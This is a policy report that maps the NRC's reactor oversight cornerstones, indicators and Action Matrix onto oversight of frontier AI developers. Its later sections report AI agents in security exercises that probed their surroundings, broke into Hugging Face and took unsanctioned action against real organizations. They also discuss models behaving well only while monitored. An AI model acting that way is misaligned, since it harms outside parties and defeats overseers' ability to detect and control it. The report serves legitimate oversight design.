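# Mapping Reactor Oversight Cornerstones onto Frontier AI Risks

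## The reactor cornerstones and how the NRC uses them

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the US federal agency that licenses commercial nuclear power plants and inspects them while they run. Since April 2000, it has assessed each plant through the Reactor Oversight Process, which divides safe operation into seven areas called cornerstones. Plant owners calculate a small set of performance indicators by fixed rules and report them every quarter, and NRC inspectors examine what the indicators leave out. The agency then uses a table called the Action Matrix to determine its response.

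Overseers of the companies that build the most capable AI systems face a similar problem. The worst accidents are rare or have never happened, the technology is inside private firms, and an overseer needs to know before something goes wrong whether a firm is managing it well. Five of the seven cornerstones concern accidents and security, and these are the candidates for translation to AI. Nobody appears to have published a mapping of the whole scheme, so the pairings, tests and grades below are original, and no regulator has tried them.

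### Why the NRC gave up its old ratings

The NRC's *Reactor oversight process basis document* (2024), Chapter 0308 of the agency's inspection manual, traces the older ratings to the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania, after which the NRC decided that every plant should undergo a periodic, intensive and open review. Staff graded each plant every 12 to 24 months, at first in seven functional areas and later in four: operations, maintenance, engineering and plant support. After the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio lost its feedwater supply in 1985, senior managers also began meeting to review the plants in their regions and put the worrying ones on a "Watch List".

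A plant on that list usually shut down for a year or two to fix its problems, which the NRC estimates may have cost $250 million to $500 million in the money of the time. Yet many people outside the agency thought the choice of plants was subjective and unpredictable. Regional administrators could veto the managers' decisions, and the outcome did not always fit the plant's data. Inspectors in different regions also gave similar problems different weight. By the late 1990s, Congress, the industry and the public were all complaining. In *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program*, the NRC's executive director for operations, King (2026), still describes the old grades as having a reputation for inconsistency and subjectivity.

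The staff's first attempt at a fix, in March 1998, was to score each inspection finding for its safety significance and add up the scores. The commissioners who head the agency objected to the scoring and to letting enforcement drive the assessment. Meanwhile, the industry's trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, had drafted a different kind of approach, based on the physical barriers that keep radioactive material away from the public, the events that challenge those barriers, and the systems that have to work during those events. It would use objective indicators with thresholds to measure each. Participants in a four-day public workshop that autumn agreed on the principles, and the staff proposed the seven cornerstones in January 1999. After a six-month trial at eight sites, the NRC put the process into effect at every operating plant on April 2, 2000.

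So much of the central idea came from the companies the NRC regulates. This helps explain why the scheme leaves well-run plants largely alone, though it isn't an argument against the idea.

### The path of an accident

The cornerstones are easiest to understand by following the course of an accident. Suppose a storm brings down the power lines to a plant. This loss of off-site power is an *initiating event*, something that upsets the plant's stability and challenges its safety functions. The reactor shuts down within seconds (a rapid shutdown is called a scram or a trip), but radioactive decay keeps heating the fuel long afterwards, so pumps have to keep water moving over it. Emergency generators must start up to power the pumps. The generators and pumps are *mitigating systems*. If they work, the event ends as a costly but harmless shutdown.

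If they fail, the water boils off, the fuel overheats, and its metal sheath, the cladding, gives way. The cladding is the innermost of three *barriers*. The second is the boundary of the reactor coolant system, meaning the vessel and pipes that hold the cooling water. The third is the containment, a heavy sealed structure that surrounds the other two. An accident that breaches several of these barriers can release radioactive material into the air that the public breathes. The NRC treats the *emergency plan* as the last layer of defense. Under the plan, the plant's staff classify the emergency, notify the authorities and recommend protective action.

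Each stage has a cornerstone, and each cornerstone has an objective:

- **Initiating events.** Limit how often something upsets the plant, whether it is running or shut down.
- **Mitigating systems.** Ensure that the safety equipment is available (in service and not out for repair), reliable (it starts and keeps running) and capable (it is equal to the job).
- **Barrier integrity.** Ensure that the cladding, the coolant boundary and the containment protect the public from releases in an accident.
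- **Emergency preparedness.** Ensure that the plant's own people can carry out the emergency plan. Action beyond the site belongs to the Federal Emergency Management Agency.

Events late in this path, such as core damage, are so rare that a plant's record of avoiding them is weak evidence of how well its owner runs it. The early stages provide more data, because scrams happen across the US fleet every year and generators can fail a test at any time. King reports, for instance, that US reactors have averaged about half as many scrams a year since 2020 as in the first five years of the process. He takes this as a sign of better performance, though not as an absolute measure of it.

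Three cornerstones fall outside the accident sequence. *Security*, which the NRC originally called physical protection, covers deliberate harm. A plant must be able to defend against a defined level of sabotage by outsiders or insiders, the "design basis threat", and must prevent the theft or loss of radioactive material. *Public radiation safety* covers exposure from routine operation, such as the small discharges of gas and liquid that every plant makes, and from the transport of waste. *Occupational radiation safety* covers the doses that workers receive. Both radiation cornerstones concern normal operation rather than accidents, and this report leaves them out of the comparison with AI.

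### From an objective to something to check

"Ensure the integrity of the barriers" is an aim, and nobody can inspect an aim. The NRC's staff went through six steps for each cornerstone to turn it into a program of work:

1. Identify the cornerstone's objective and scope.
2. Identify the desired results and the important attributes of plant performance.
3. Identify what to measure in order to know that the plant meets the objective.
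4. Determine which of those things performance indicators can monitor adequately.
5. Determine whether inspection or some other source of information must supplement the indicators.
6. Set the thresholds at which the NRC takes additional action.

Some cornerstones are only partly covered by indicators. Barrier integrity, for example, has monthly indicators for two of its three barriers. Damaged cladding, the first barrier, lets radioactive iodine into the cooling water, so the water's radioactivity is a workable indicator. For the second, the coolant system, plants measure leakage in gallons per minute. The third, the containment, has no indicator and depends wholly on inspection. Its diagram once included an indicator, but the NRC removed it when it revised Chapter 0308 in 2007.

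The staff looked for an objective indicator first. Where they found none, or found one that covered too little, they specified an inspection. The NRC adopted the principle that baseline inspection covers every risk-significant aspect of performance that the indicators do not adequately cover. Subjects without a good indicator therefore stayed under oversight, but the work moved from the plant's data clerks to the NRC's inspectors. This rule may be the most useful part of the reactor scheme for AI, where good indicators are scarce.

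Baseline inspection is the minimum every plant receives, however well it performs. As the NRC's *ROP Framework* sets out, inspectors examine areas where indicators are missing or incomplete, check that the figures a plant reports are accurate, and review how well the owner finds and fixes its own problems. At least two resident inspectors work at each site. According to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*, the whole program took about 2,000 hours a year at a typical two-reactor site before the Commission voted for changes in March 2026. Those changes, together with others, cut the hours by 38%.

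Three features of a plant, which the NRC calls cross-cutting areas, affect every cornerstone: human performance, the owner's ability to identify and resolve problems, and a "safety-conscious work environment", where employees can raise concerns without fear of retaliation. The NRC initially decided not to assess safety culture separately because it assumed that a bad one would eventually push an indicator over its threshold or show up in a baseline inspection. In 2004 the Commission told the staff to address safety culture more fully, and a revision followed in June 2006. When the staff reviewed the data in 2014, they found that their formal warnings about cross-cutting problems were not a precursor to declining performance.

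### The public indicators

Sixteen indicators are public. The table follows the NRC's *Inspection Manual by Cornerstone* and gives the values at which each indicator moves from Green, the normal range, to White, Yellow or Red, in order of increasing seriousness.

| Cornerstone | Indicator | White | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned scrams per 7,000 hours of reactor operation | > 3 | > 6 | > 25 |
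| | Unplanned power changes of more than 20% of full power, per 7,000 hours | > 6 | – | – |
| | Unplanned scrams with complications, over four quarters | > 1 | – | – |
| Mitigating systems | Failures that did or could prevent a safety function, over four quarters | > 5 or > 6, by reactor type | – | – |
| | Five indexes of unavailability plus unreliability, over 12 quarters: emergency AC power; high-pressure injection; heat removal; residual heat removal; cooling water | > 0.000001, or a component past its own limit | > 0.00001 | > 0.0001 |
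| Barrier integrity | Radioactivity of the cooling water, as a share of the permitted limit | > 50% | > 100% | – |
| | Leakage from the coolant system, as a share of the permitted limit | > 50% | > 100% | – |
| Emergency preparedness | Share of drill, exercise and real tasks done accurately and on time, over eight quarters | < 90% | < 70% | – |
| | Share of key responders who took part in a drill, exercise or real event, over eight quarters | < 80% | < 60% | – |
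| | Emergency facilities or equipment out of action for more than 168 hours with no substitute | 1 or more | 3 or more | – |
| Public radiation safety | Releases above set dose values | > 1 | > 3 | – |
| Occupational radiation safety | Lapses in the control of high-radiation areas, plus unintended exposures | > 2 | > 5 | – |
| Security | Not public | | | |

The scram indicator counts scrams per 7,000 hours of operation, which is roughly how long a typical reactor runs in a year. Dividing by running time keeps a plant that was shut down for half the year from looking better than it is.

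The list mixes several kinds of measurement. Scrams are actual events. The five indexes describe equipment that sits idle most of the time, so plants can compile them only by testing that equipment and logging its repairs. Coolant radioactivity is a physical reading. The drill figures are scores from rehearsals, because real emergencies are too rare to supply enough data. Only the scram rate and the five indexes have a Red threshold. They also feed most directly into estimates of the chance of core damage, which the NRC used to set its more serious thresholds where it could.

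Plants calculate the numbers using the Nuclear Energy Institute guideline NEI 99-02, whose eighth revision has applied since January 2025. According to the NRC, a standing question-and-answer process handles disputes over the guideline's meaning. Even for something as simple as counting scrams, keeping the answers comparable takes a rulebook and regular meetings.

The NRC also adds and retires indicators. At the start of 2025 it retired one that tracked whether warning sirens worked and added a count of emergency facilities and equipment out of action. In June 2025 Gavrilas (2025), then the agency's executive director, announced in *Recommendations for Revising the Reactor Oversight Process* a review of every indicator, the first since 2006. She expected new indicators to widen the coverage of each cornerstone. Eight months later King reported that the staff had dropped the wholesale revision.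 Industry representatives had told them that the NRC could already use existing plant data to direct its inspections without new indicators, and the staff concluded that the benefits would be smaller than they had expected. They planned to review the indicators one at a time instead. According to an NRC meeting summary, in early 2026 the industry was drafting papers on the complicated-scram indicator and the five indexes.

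Security indicators exist, but outsiders cannot see the results. The original indicators tracked the availability of security equipment and failures in personnel screening. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the NRC grew wary of publishing anything that could help an attacker, and in November 2004 the Commission decided to withhold the details of security findings and indicators. For some years the staff also assessed security in a separate process, which made it hard to judge a plant as a whole. They brought security back into the common Action Matrix in July 2012. Public letters to a plant now disclose only that some security result was worse than Green, without giving the number of such results or their colors.

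### Colors and the Action Matrix

Indicators and inspection findings get the same four colors. Inspectors and risk analysts assign a finding's color through the significance determination process. The NRC designed the thresholds so that a White finding and a White indicator would have the same safety significance and call for the same response. This lets the staff compare numerical indicators with findings that rest on judgment.

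Chapter 0308 defines the colors as bands of response. In the Green band, the plant fully meets the cornerstone's objectives, and its owner deals with any problems. In White, the plant still meets the objectives but with a minimal reduction in safety margin, and in Yellow it meets them with a significant reduction. Red means an unacceptable loss of margin, although some margin remains before the public faces undue risk. The NRC ties the bands to *core damage frequency*, the estimated yearly chance that a reactor's fuel suffers damage. White corresponds to an increase of up to one in 100,000 a year, Yellow to an increase of up to one in 10,000, and Red to anything larger. The agency's *ROP Framework* web page describes the loss of margin at Yellow as "minimal", but the manual is the better guide because the staff have to follow it.

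Each quarter the NRC places every plant in one of five columns of the Action Matrix. The current rules are in the NRC's *Operating Reactor Assessment Program* (2026):

- **Column 1.** All results are Green. The plant receives baseline inspection and nothing more.
- **Column 2.** The plant has one or more White results. Inspectors return to check the owner's analysis of what went wrong.
- **Column 3.** The plant has one Yellow result. Inspectors assess for themselves how far the problem extends, and the owner must consider whether its safety culture contributed.
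- **Column 4.** The plant has several Yellow results or one Red. The NRC expects the owner to bring in a third party to assess its safety culture and to explain its plans to the Commission, normally within six months. The agency can issue orders, up to a shutdown.
- **Column 5.** The NRC no longer has reasonable assurance that the owner can or will operate safely. It orders the plant to shut down.

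The columns are less severe than the colors. A single Yellow result may be serious in its own area but reduce the safety of the whole plant only slightly, because other layers of defense remain. For the same reason, a Red result does not by itself close a plant.

If an indicator turns White and recovers in a later quarter before the follow-up inspection is complete, the NRC opens a stand-in finding of the same color, which counts until inspectors are satisfied. Without this rule, an owner could wait for the average to improve and never explain what had happened.

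The scheme has had trouble from the start with how to treat an accumulation of small problems. In June 1999 the Commission told the staff to stop exploring ways to analyze the combined risk of many minor issues. The Action Matrix still counted some of them together, since three White results in one area put a plant in Column 3. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2026) records that the Commission abolished that rule in January 2026. White findings that the plant's own staff identify no longer count toward a column, although inspectors still follow them up. Gavrilas had argued that crediting owners for such discoveries would encourage them to look, and that no plant had reached Column 3 through accumulated Whites since 2015. The point about incentives is reasonable. The historical point shows that the rule was seldom needed while the fleet was doing well, but it doesn't show that several small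 failures at one plant are harmless.

For 2025 the NRC placed 90 of 95 reactors in the first column, the top category, and the other five in the second, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *NRC issues 2025 reactor report*.

### Frontier AI

On the AI side of the comparison, a *model* is a computer system that has learned from very large amounts of text and other data to answer questions, write programs and do many other tasks. What it has learned is stored in a file of billions of numbers, called the *model weights*. Anyone who copies that file can run the model on suitable computers, with or without the permission of the company that made it. *Frontier developers* are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep them secret and sell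 access to the model over the internet.

A model becomes an *agent* when someone connects it to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, and lets it carry out a task in many steps without approving each one. Its mistakes can then include harmful actions, such as deleting a database, as well as the bad answers a chatbot might give.

Developers also use their own models inside the company, often before release, to write software and run experiments. This practice, called *internal deployment*, has no close parallel in nuclear power. A power reactor needs an operating license before it starts up, and resident inspectors are there when it does, but a new AI model can do months of work inside a company before anyone outside knows it exists.

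The harms that worry governments and developers fall into *risk domains*, such as help with biological weapons, cyberattacks, and *loss of control*. Loss of control means that AI systems act against their developers' intentions in ways that people cannot readily stop or reverse. Developers respond with *safeguards*, such as filters that block dangerous requests, monitors that track agents' actions, and procedures for shutting a model down. They also run *capability evaluations*, which test what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a pathogen.

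The NRC's indicators, such as scram rates and drill scores, measure how well a company runs its plant. Capability evaluations, the most familiar numbers in AI safety, instead measure the hazard that a developer has to manage, so a careful developer and a careless one with equally capable models would get the same score.

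## How to test whether a cornerstone has an AI counterpart

Reactor cornerstones and AI risk domains are different kinds of things, so it would be a mistake to pair them, for example by matching initiating events with cyberattacks or barrier integrity with loss of control. The cornerstones from initiating events to emergency preparedness are successive defenses against a single accident, a release of radioactive material. The security cornerstone protects those defenses from people who want to defeat them. AI risk domains are separate harms, and each arises in its own way and needs its own defenses. For example, a filter that blocks questions about nerve agents won't stop a coding agent from wiping a database.

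So the comparison has to be a grid, with cornerstones as rows and risk domains as columns. Filling in a cell means identifying whatever serves that cornerstone's function in that risk domain, and checking whether anyone can measure it.

### The grid

Most of the risk domains here come from two lists. The first is in the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a technology policy center at Georgetown University, the code requires developers to always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offense; and harmful manipulation. The second is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a proposal for federal law from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). It covers the same four risks in slightly different words and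 adds automated AI research, in which models build later models. ARI argues that such research could speed up the dangers in every other domain, and proposes that developers file quarterly disclosures about it.

Neither list has a separate domain for the theft of model weights, presumably because theft is a route to harm and not a harm itself. It gets a column here because a thief who runs a copied model on other computers escapes all the developer's filters and monitors. Reactor security also covers theft, but an inventory check can reveal stolen fuel and not copied weights, because the original file stays in place. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, Sastry and colleagues find no direct nuclear parallel for the way a model can spread once its weights are out.

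Weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation share a column in the table because developers use much the same equipment against all three. The entries are candidates, and some may turn out to be impossible to measure.

| Cornerstone | Misuse for weapons, cyberattacks or manipulation | Loss of control | Automated AI research | Model theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | A user tries to get dangerous help | An agent takes a harmful step that nobody authorized | Research by AI goes into use without review | Someone tries to reach the weights |
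| Mitigating systems | Filters and account monitoring | Monitors on agents, human approval, shutdown | Human review of the research | Intrusion alarms, cutting off access |
| Barrier integrity | Limits on who can use the riskiest functions | Sealed-off computing environments, narrow permissions | Limits on what research agents can change or launch | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data |
| Emergency preparedness | Suspending access, warning the authorities | Stopping the agents, warning the authorities | Halting the research | Warning the authorities, though nobody can recall the copy |
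| Security | Stopping an insider from disabling a filter | Stopping people or agents from tampering with monitors | Stopping sabotage of the research | Stopping spies, criminals and bribed employees |

The grid works best for models that stay on the developer's own computers. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that a reactor needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while a model spreads cheaply once its weights are public. After that, most of the misuse column depends on whoever is running the model, and the developer's figures can't cover it.

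The two radiation cornerstones have looser counterparts. Public radiation safety concerns small exposures from normal operation, which might correspond to the everyday harms of a working chatbot, such as bad medical advice or leaked personal details. Occupational radiation safety might correspond to the welfare of people whom developers pay to read and label disturbing material. Both are reasonable subjects for a regulator, but neither concerns the events that lead to a catastrophe.

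### The six tests

A candidate for a cell has to pass six tests to count as a routine indicator. They are original to this comparison.

1. *Same job.* The item stands at the same point on the path to harm as its reactor counterpart and does the same work there.
2. *Rate.* People can count it and divide the count by some measure of activity, such as hours of operation or requests handled.
3. *Quarterly reading.* It happens often enough, or someone can test it often enough, to give a meaningful figure every quarter.
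4. *Self-revealing.* It comes to light without anyone having to search for it.
5. *Known risk.* A worse reading means more risk, by an amount that someone can estimate.
6. *Outside check.* Somebody other than the developer can verify the figure.

The rate test is needed because a developer with a billion users will see more attempted misuse than one with a million, even if its users are no more likely to attempt it. The self-revealing test is needed because a count can also depend on how hard the developer searches. If attempts to misuse a model show up only when the developer searches its logs, a developer that searches twice as hard may report twice as many. The more careful developer then looks worse, and the easiest way to improve the figure is to stop searching.

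The NRC's *Technical Basis for Performance Indicators* (2024) lists six criteria that the agency's staff used to choose reactor indicators. An indicator had to be objectively measurable, allow a threshold based on risk, sample its area reasonably, be valid and verifiable, encourage appropriate action by the plant and the agency, and leave time to correct problems before they endangered the public. Four of these correspond roughly to the tests for AI. The same-job test has no NRC equivalent because the NRC was designing for reactors and had nothing to translate. The AI tests leave out incentives and early warning, which depend partly on how an overseer uses the indicator. This is a limitation, because an indicator could pass every AI test and still do harm.

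### Trying the tests on reactor scrams

The count of unplanned scrams is the simplest figure in the reactor scheme and shows what a pass looks like. Plants calculate it as follows:

*indicator value = unplanned scrams in the past four quarters × 7,000 ÷ hours of operation in the past four quarters*

Only hours when the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction) count as operation. A plant with four scrams in 8,000 such hours scores 4 × 7,000 ÷ 8,000, or 3.5.

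That puts the plant in White. The NRC's *Performance Indicators* page, last reviewed in August 2025, lists thresholds of 3, 6 and 25, the same as an NRC page archived in January 2009. With three scrams instead of four, the plant would score 2.6 and be Green. Four scrams in only 4,000 hours would score 7.0, which is Yellow. To reach Red in 8,000 hours, a plant would need 29 scrams, or more than one every two weeks.

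The indicator passes the same-job test because it supplies the standard. Dividing scrams by running time gives a rate, which plants update each quarter. A scram is hard to overlook because the reactor stops producing power. NRC inspectors follow up every unplanned scram, and outsiders can keep a rough tally from the NRC's *Power Reactor Status Report*, a daily public list of each reactor's power level with a column for scrams. King describes scram data as objective and generally not open to interpretation.

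The known-risk test is the hardest to pass. To set the Yellow and Red thresholds for scrams, analysts used computer models of accident risk for a sample of plants, raising the scram rate until the estimated core damage frequency had increased enough to count as each color. The White threshold depends much less on these models. The NRC picked a value that about 95% of plants had stayed below, then used the models to check that it was reasonable.

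A closely related indicator, which counts scrams "with complications", works less well. These are scrams in which something else also went wrong, such as the loss of the main water supply to the steam generators, and plants identify them with a flow chart. Riti (2026), in *Reactor Oversight Process Whitepaper*, argues on behalf of the Nuclear Energy Institute that the NRC should drop the indicator. Four of the eight formal questions that the industry had submitted about indicators since 2022 concerned it, and its threshold is not based on risk estimates. The institute represents the companies that the NRC measures, so it has reason to want fewer indicators. The NRC had also found that the indicator responded to every significant scram event in its comparison for which there was enough information. Still, the number of questions suggests that a serious event is much harder to define than to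 count. Engineers have argued for years about which scrams are complicated, and "serious AI incident" is a much vaguer category.

Even the simple count has caused arguments about incentives. Operators can trip a reactor by hand when something looks wrong, and some industry representatives feared that counting these manual scrams would make operators hesitate. The NRC tested a replacement for six months, concluded that it would probably miss some scrams, and kept the original. Counting emergency shutdowns of AI agents would create the same problem, because an overseer would want staff to shut agents down early, but a bad score for doing so would discourage them.

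### The three grades

Each item in the grid gets one of three grades:

- A **routine indicator** passes all six tests.
- A **partial indicator** does the same job as its reactor counterpart and gives someone a figure to report, but fails at least one of the other tests.
- **None** means that nothing does the job, or that something does but nobody can put a useful number on it.

These grades are strict enough that most of the NRC's own indicators would earn only a partial. The five indexes of safety equipment and the drill scores fail the self-revealing test because they depend on tests and rehearsals. The count of unplanned power changes is not directly tied to risk, and the NRC based its threshold on the spread of figures across the industry.

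A partial indicator can still be informative. Before adopting the scheme, the NRC's staff compared the proposed indicators with senior managers' earlier ratings of 17 reactors. The indicators generally distinguished the best plants from the worst but were less good at identifying average ones. The two that matched the managers' ratings most closely were unplanned power changes and failures of safety systems, neither of which has a threshold based on risk. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because complaints that those ratings were subjective were a large part of the reason for the reform. But it suggests that an overseer should collect partial indicators and use them to decide where inspectors look.

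Some of the poorly rated reactors had design problems that no valid indicator covered, and the NRC left those to its inspectors. A grade of "none" likewise means an inspector has to examine the subject directly, even if the developer scores well elsewhere.

### What capability evaluations are for

Scores from capability evaluations don't belong in the grid, even though there are already plenty of them. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) separates key risk indicators, which are proxies for the level of risk, from key control indicators, which are proxies for how well the developer's countermeasures work. It treats a model's level of capability as the most important key risk indicator. Figures such as the number of "jailbreaks" a month, where users get past a model's safeguards, are key control indicators, and are much closer to what the NRC collects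 from plants.

Campos and colleagues pair risk indicators with control indicators. If a risk indicator reaches its threshold, the paired control indicator must reach its own. In an invented example, once a model scores 60% on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, its developer has to maintain a specified level of security to keep the yearly risk of $500 million in economic damage below 1%. They acknowledge that nobody can yet calculate such links with much confidence, but the example still illustrates the logic. The 60% score indicates how strong the developer's defenses need to be, but doesn't measure how strong they are.

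A capability score is roughly equivalent to the amount of fuel in a reactor core. A larger core can release more radioactive material, but the NRC doesn't give a plant a White for being large. If an overseer graded developers on capability scores, each new model would push its maker toward Red, even if the maker had doubled its security. Developers could then improve their grades by testing their models poorly. For this reason, Campos and colleagues want protocols that estimate the upper limit of what a model can do, using as much effort as a real attacker would.

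Evaluations are still important alongside the grid because they show which columns matter for a particular model and how strict the thresholds should be. A model that can't help anyone make a pathogen doesn't need a filter for pathogen questions. A model's abilities can change after release, when people connect it to new tools or find better ways to prompt it, so Campos and colleagues would repeat the evaluations during training and deployment. But evaluations are an uncertain measure even of the hazard. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists several unsettled questions about them, including how far anyone can rely on them for decisions about risk and how to infer real-world effects from them, especially where many AI systems interact.

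How a developer conducts its evaluations is a matter of performance. An overseer can check whether the tests took place on time and whether the company acted on the results. Under ARI's proposal, federal teams would test the models, and a separate team would examine each developer's practices. The tests might reveal that a model had crossed a danger threshold and the company had done nothing, while the examination might reveal that the company had never run the test.

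Hazard and performance partly overlap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025) summarizes the EU code as treating a model's propensities (what it tends to do) and affordances (what it has access to) as sources of risk alongside its capabilities. But a tendency to ignore instructions depends partly on how the developer trained the model, and the developer largely decides what the model can access. A test of propensities therefore also measures some of the developer's work, and might belong in the loss-of-control column.

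### Whether reactors are a fair comparison

Most comparisons between AI and nuclear technology concern weapons, arms races and treaties. Hatz sorts 43 works into four groups, and only the group on domestic safety regulation deals mainly with the kind of oversight reactors receive. She describes that group as relatively new and "quite optimistic".

*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues for comparing frontier AI to civilian nuclear power. It examines nuclear energy, aviation software, healthcare and cybersecurity, and calls nuclear energy "the most direct parallel" to frontier AI in its potential for catastrophe. Both industries offer real benefits, and both could cause more damage than any company could pay for. The paper compares a reactor meltdown with a takeover by a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with its developers' intentions, and sets the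 arms race aside. As a warning, it cites an account in which Japanese regulation before the 2011 Fukushima disaster let serious safety problems persist despite formal compliance. This is a reason to worry about overseeing AI developers mainly by numbers.

Critics of the analogy note that a reactor is a bounded machine with known ways of failing. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) contrasts the limited number of reactor accident patterns with the many possible designs and failures of AI systems. Redundancy also works less well in software, because a second copy of a filter will miss the same request as the first, whereas a second emergency generator may well start when the first one doesn't.

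The objection applies most strongly to the methods behind the NRC's risk thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, the first large-scale use of event trees, which follow an accident forward from its start, and fault trees, which work backward from a failure to its causes. These methods assume that analysts can list most of the ways a system can fail in advance, which *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) explains is difficult with AI. Engineers can break a power system into generators, lines and transformers and combine the failure rates of the parts, but a modern model has no such parts. A model may also develop new ways to fail, and the paper compares it to a control system that could rewrite its own logic while running.

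The objection is largely correct, but it is less of a problem for indicators than for risk models. A plant can count reactor trips without knowing why they happened, and an AI developer could count unauthorized actions by AI agents in the same way, provided that the actions were discovered. The NRC also never assumed that it could foresee everything. In its guidance on indicators, it expects a few significant events to occur with little or no advance sign of declining performance, and it relies on follow-up inspections to find the causes.

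*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* describes a risk assessment method adapted for AI. Assessors work through a catalog of hazards, trace how each could lead to harm, and assign a broad band of risk instead of an exact probability. They also write down their assumptions. This approach is sensible, but a band based on judgment can't support thresholds the way the scram models supported the NRC's.

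Hatz defends the analogy differently. She argues that it can be useful even if the two fields are not closely similar, because we learn something from finding out that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. If AI systems are harder to understand than reactors, that is a poor reason to oversee them less. *Affirmative safety* (2024), which draws on practice in nuclear power and aviation, treats poor understanding of a system as itself a source of risk.

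The differences matter most for two of the six tests. Few AI measures are likely to pass the known-risk test, because without a reliable list of the ways an AI system can fail, it is hard to estimate how much extra risk a worse reading represents. The self-revealing test is difficult because an AI system, unlike a broken pump, could behave well only when it detected monitoring, and so produce good readings for as long as it was monitored.

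## Initiating events: counting misuse attempts and agent incidents

An unplanned scram has two plausible counterparts in AI. A person may try to get a model's help with something harmful, or an AI agent may take a harmful step that nobody authorized. These need separate counts because developers train the agents and set their permissions, but have much less control over what users try to do.

Unlike scrams, misuse attempts and agent incidents enter the figures only if someone detects them. A good test for any counting rule is a case from July 2026, in which agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, and OpenAI took nine days to realize it.

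### Misuse attempts

Suppose a misuse attempt means a conversation in which a user asks for help that the developer's published rules forbid. It counts whether or not the model complies, because an initiating event comes before the safeguards operate. The natural denominator is the number of conversations in the quarter.

In a hypothetical example, a large developer handles 400 million conversations in a quarter and finds 2,000 misuse attempts, while a small one handles 20 million and finds 300. The large developer finds nearly seven times as many attempts, but its rate is a third of the small developer's, at 5 per million conversations compared with 15. The small developer's rate may be higher because it never checks who its customers are, or because it reads its logs more closely.

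Counting accounts would be worse than counting conversations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026, describes an operator in Bangladesh who ran a fake-news business through 29 accounts. In another case, a single account was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers.

Careful users split their work across many sessions, as Anthropic found weapons developers doing to conceal what they were building. A count of attempts therefore includes every request from a clumsy user who asks outright but may miss a skilled user entirely. A jump in the count could mean that more amateurs are trying, which is one reason it fails the known-risk test. Investigators could also report *projects*, meaning all the conversations they have traced to one group with one aim, though they could report only the projects they find.

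### Agent incidents

An agent incident here is any step that exceeds the permissions an agent's operators gave it and reaches a system, a record or a person outside the agent's workspace. Linked steps count as one incident. Steps that a safeguard stops go into a separate tally, much as the NRC separates unplanned power changes, which are smaller upsets, from scrams.

The definition leaves out motive. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) proposes that developers report misbehavior by their internal models, which it distinguishes from bugs and failures of ability, where the model isn't intentionally working against its developer's wishes. This distinction is useful for finding causes but a poor basis for counting, because an agent that wipes a database in confusion does the same damage as one that does it deliberately, and working out what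 the agent intended could take months.

Delaney and colleagues also want a low threshold for reporting observed misbehavior, so that warning signs come out early. A low threshold would also help with a quarterly figure, which needs a steady supply of incidents. There seem to be enough of them. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the independent evaluator METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, and it wants companies to log them systematically.

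The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Both developers in this table are invented:

| | Incidents | Agent-hours | Tasks | Per million agent-hours | Per million tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer A | 6 | 3 million | 1 million | 2 | 6 |
| Developer B | 4 | 800,000 | 1.6 million | 5 | 2.5 |

Developer A's agents work for three hours on a typical task and Developer B's for half an hour, so A looks better when incidents are counted per hour and B when they are counted per task. Counting per hour is better, because when OpenAI studied the agents behind the Hugging Face break-in, it found that the longer an agent worked, the more likely it was to start probing its surroundings and join the break-in. But the amount of work done in an hour varies, since an agent on faster chips gets more done.

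The kind of work also affects the rate. OpenAI was running 898 security exercises, including 198 that no model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 22% of the set but 93% of the exercises that misbehaving agents discussed with each other. In a follow-up experiment, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell by a factor of more than 100 when they ran with the software and instructions that OpenAI's customers get. Developers should therefore report testing and ordinary use separately, because otherwise a developer could improve its score by dropping its hardest safety tests.

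### Better monitoring raises the count

The number of reported incidents equals the number of true incidents multiplied by the share that the developer detects. In this invented case, a developer makes its agents safer and improves its monitoring at the same time:

| | First quarter | Second quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 10 million |
| True incidents | 100 | 60 |
| Share detected | 20% | 70% |
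| Reported incidents | 20 | 42 |
| True rate per million agent-hours | 10 | 6 |
| Reported rate per million agent-hours | 2 | 4.2 |

The true number of incidents falls by 40% while the reported number more than doubles. If White began at 3 incidents per million agent-hours, the developer would go from Green to White in the quarter when it became safer. With its old monitoring, it would have reported only 12 incidents, a rate of 1.2, and stayed Green.

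This problem has already come up in practice. The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* (2026) describes agents that took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations during a security test. AISI had no monitoring built to watch the test itself, and found out only because its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It has since begun auditing past tests for similar behavior that nobody noticed, so its count for earlier periods may go up.

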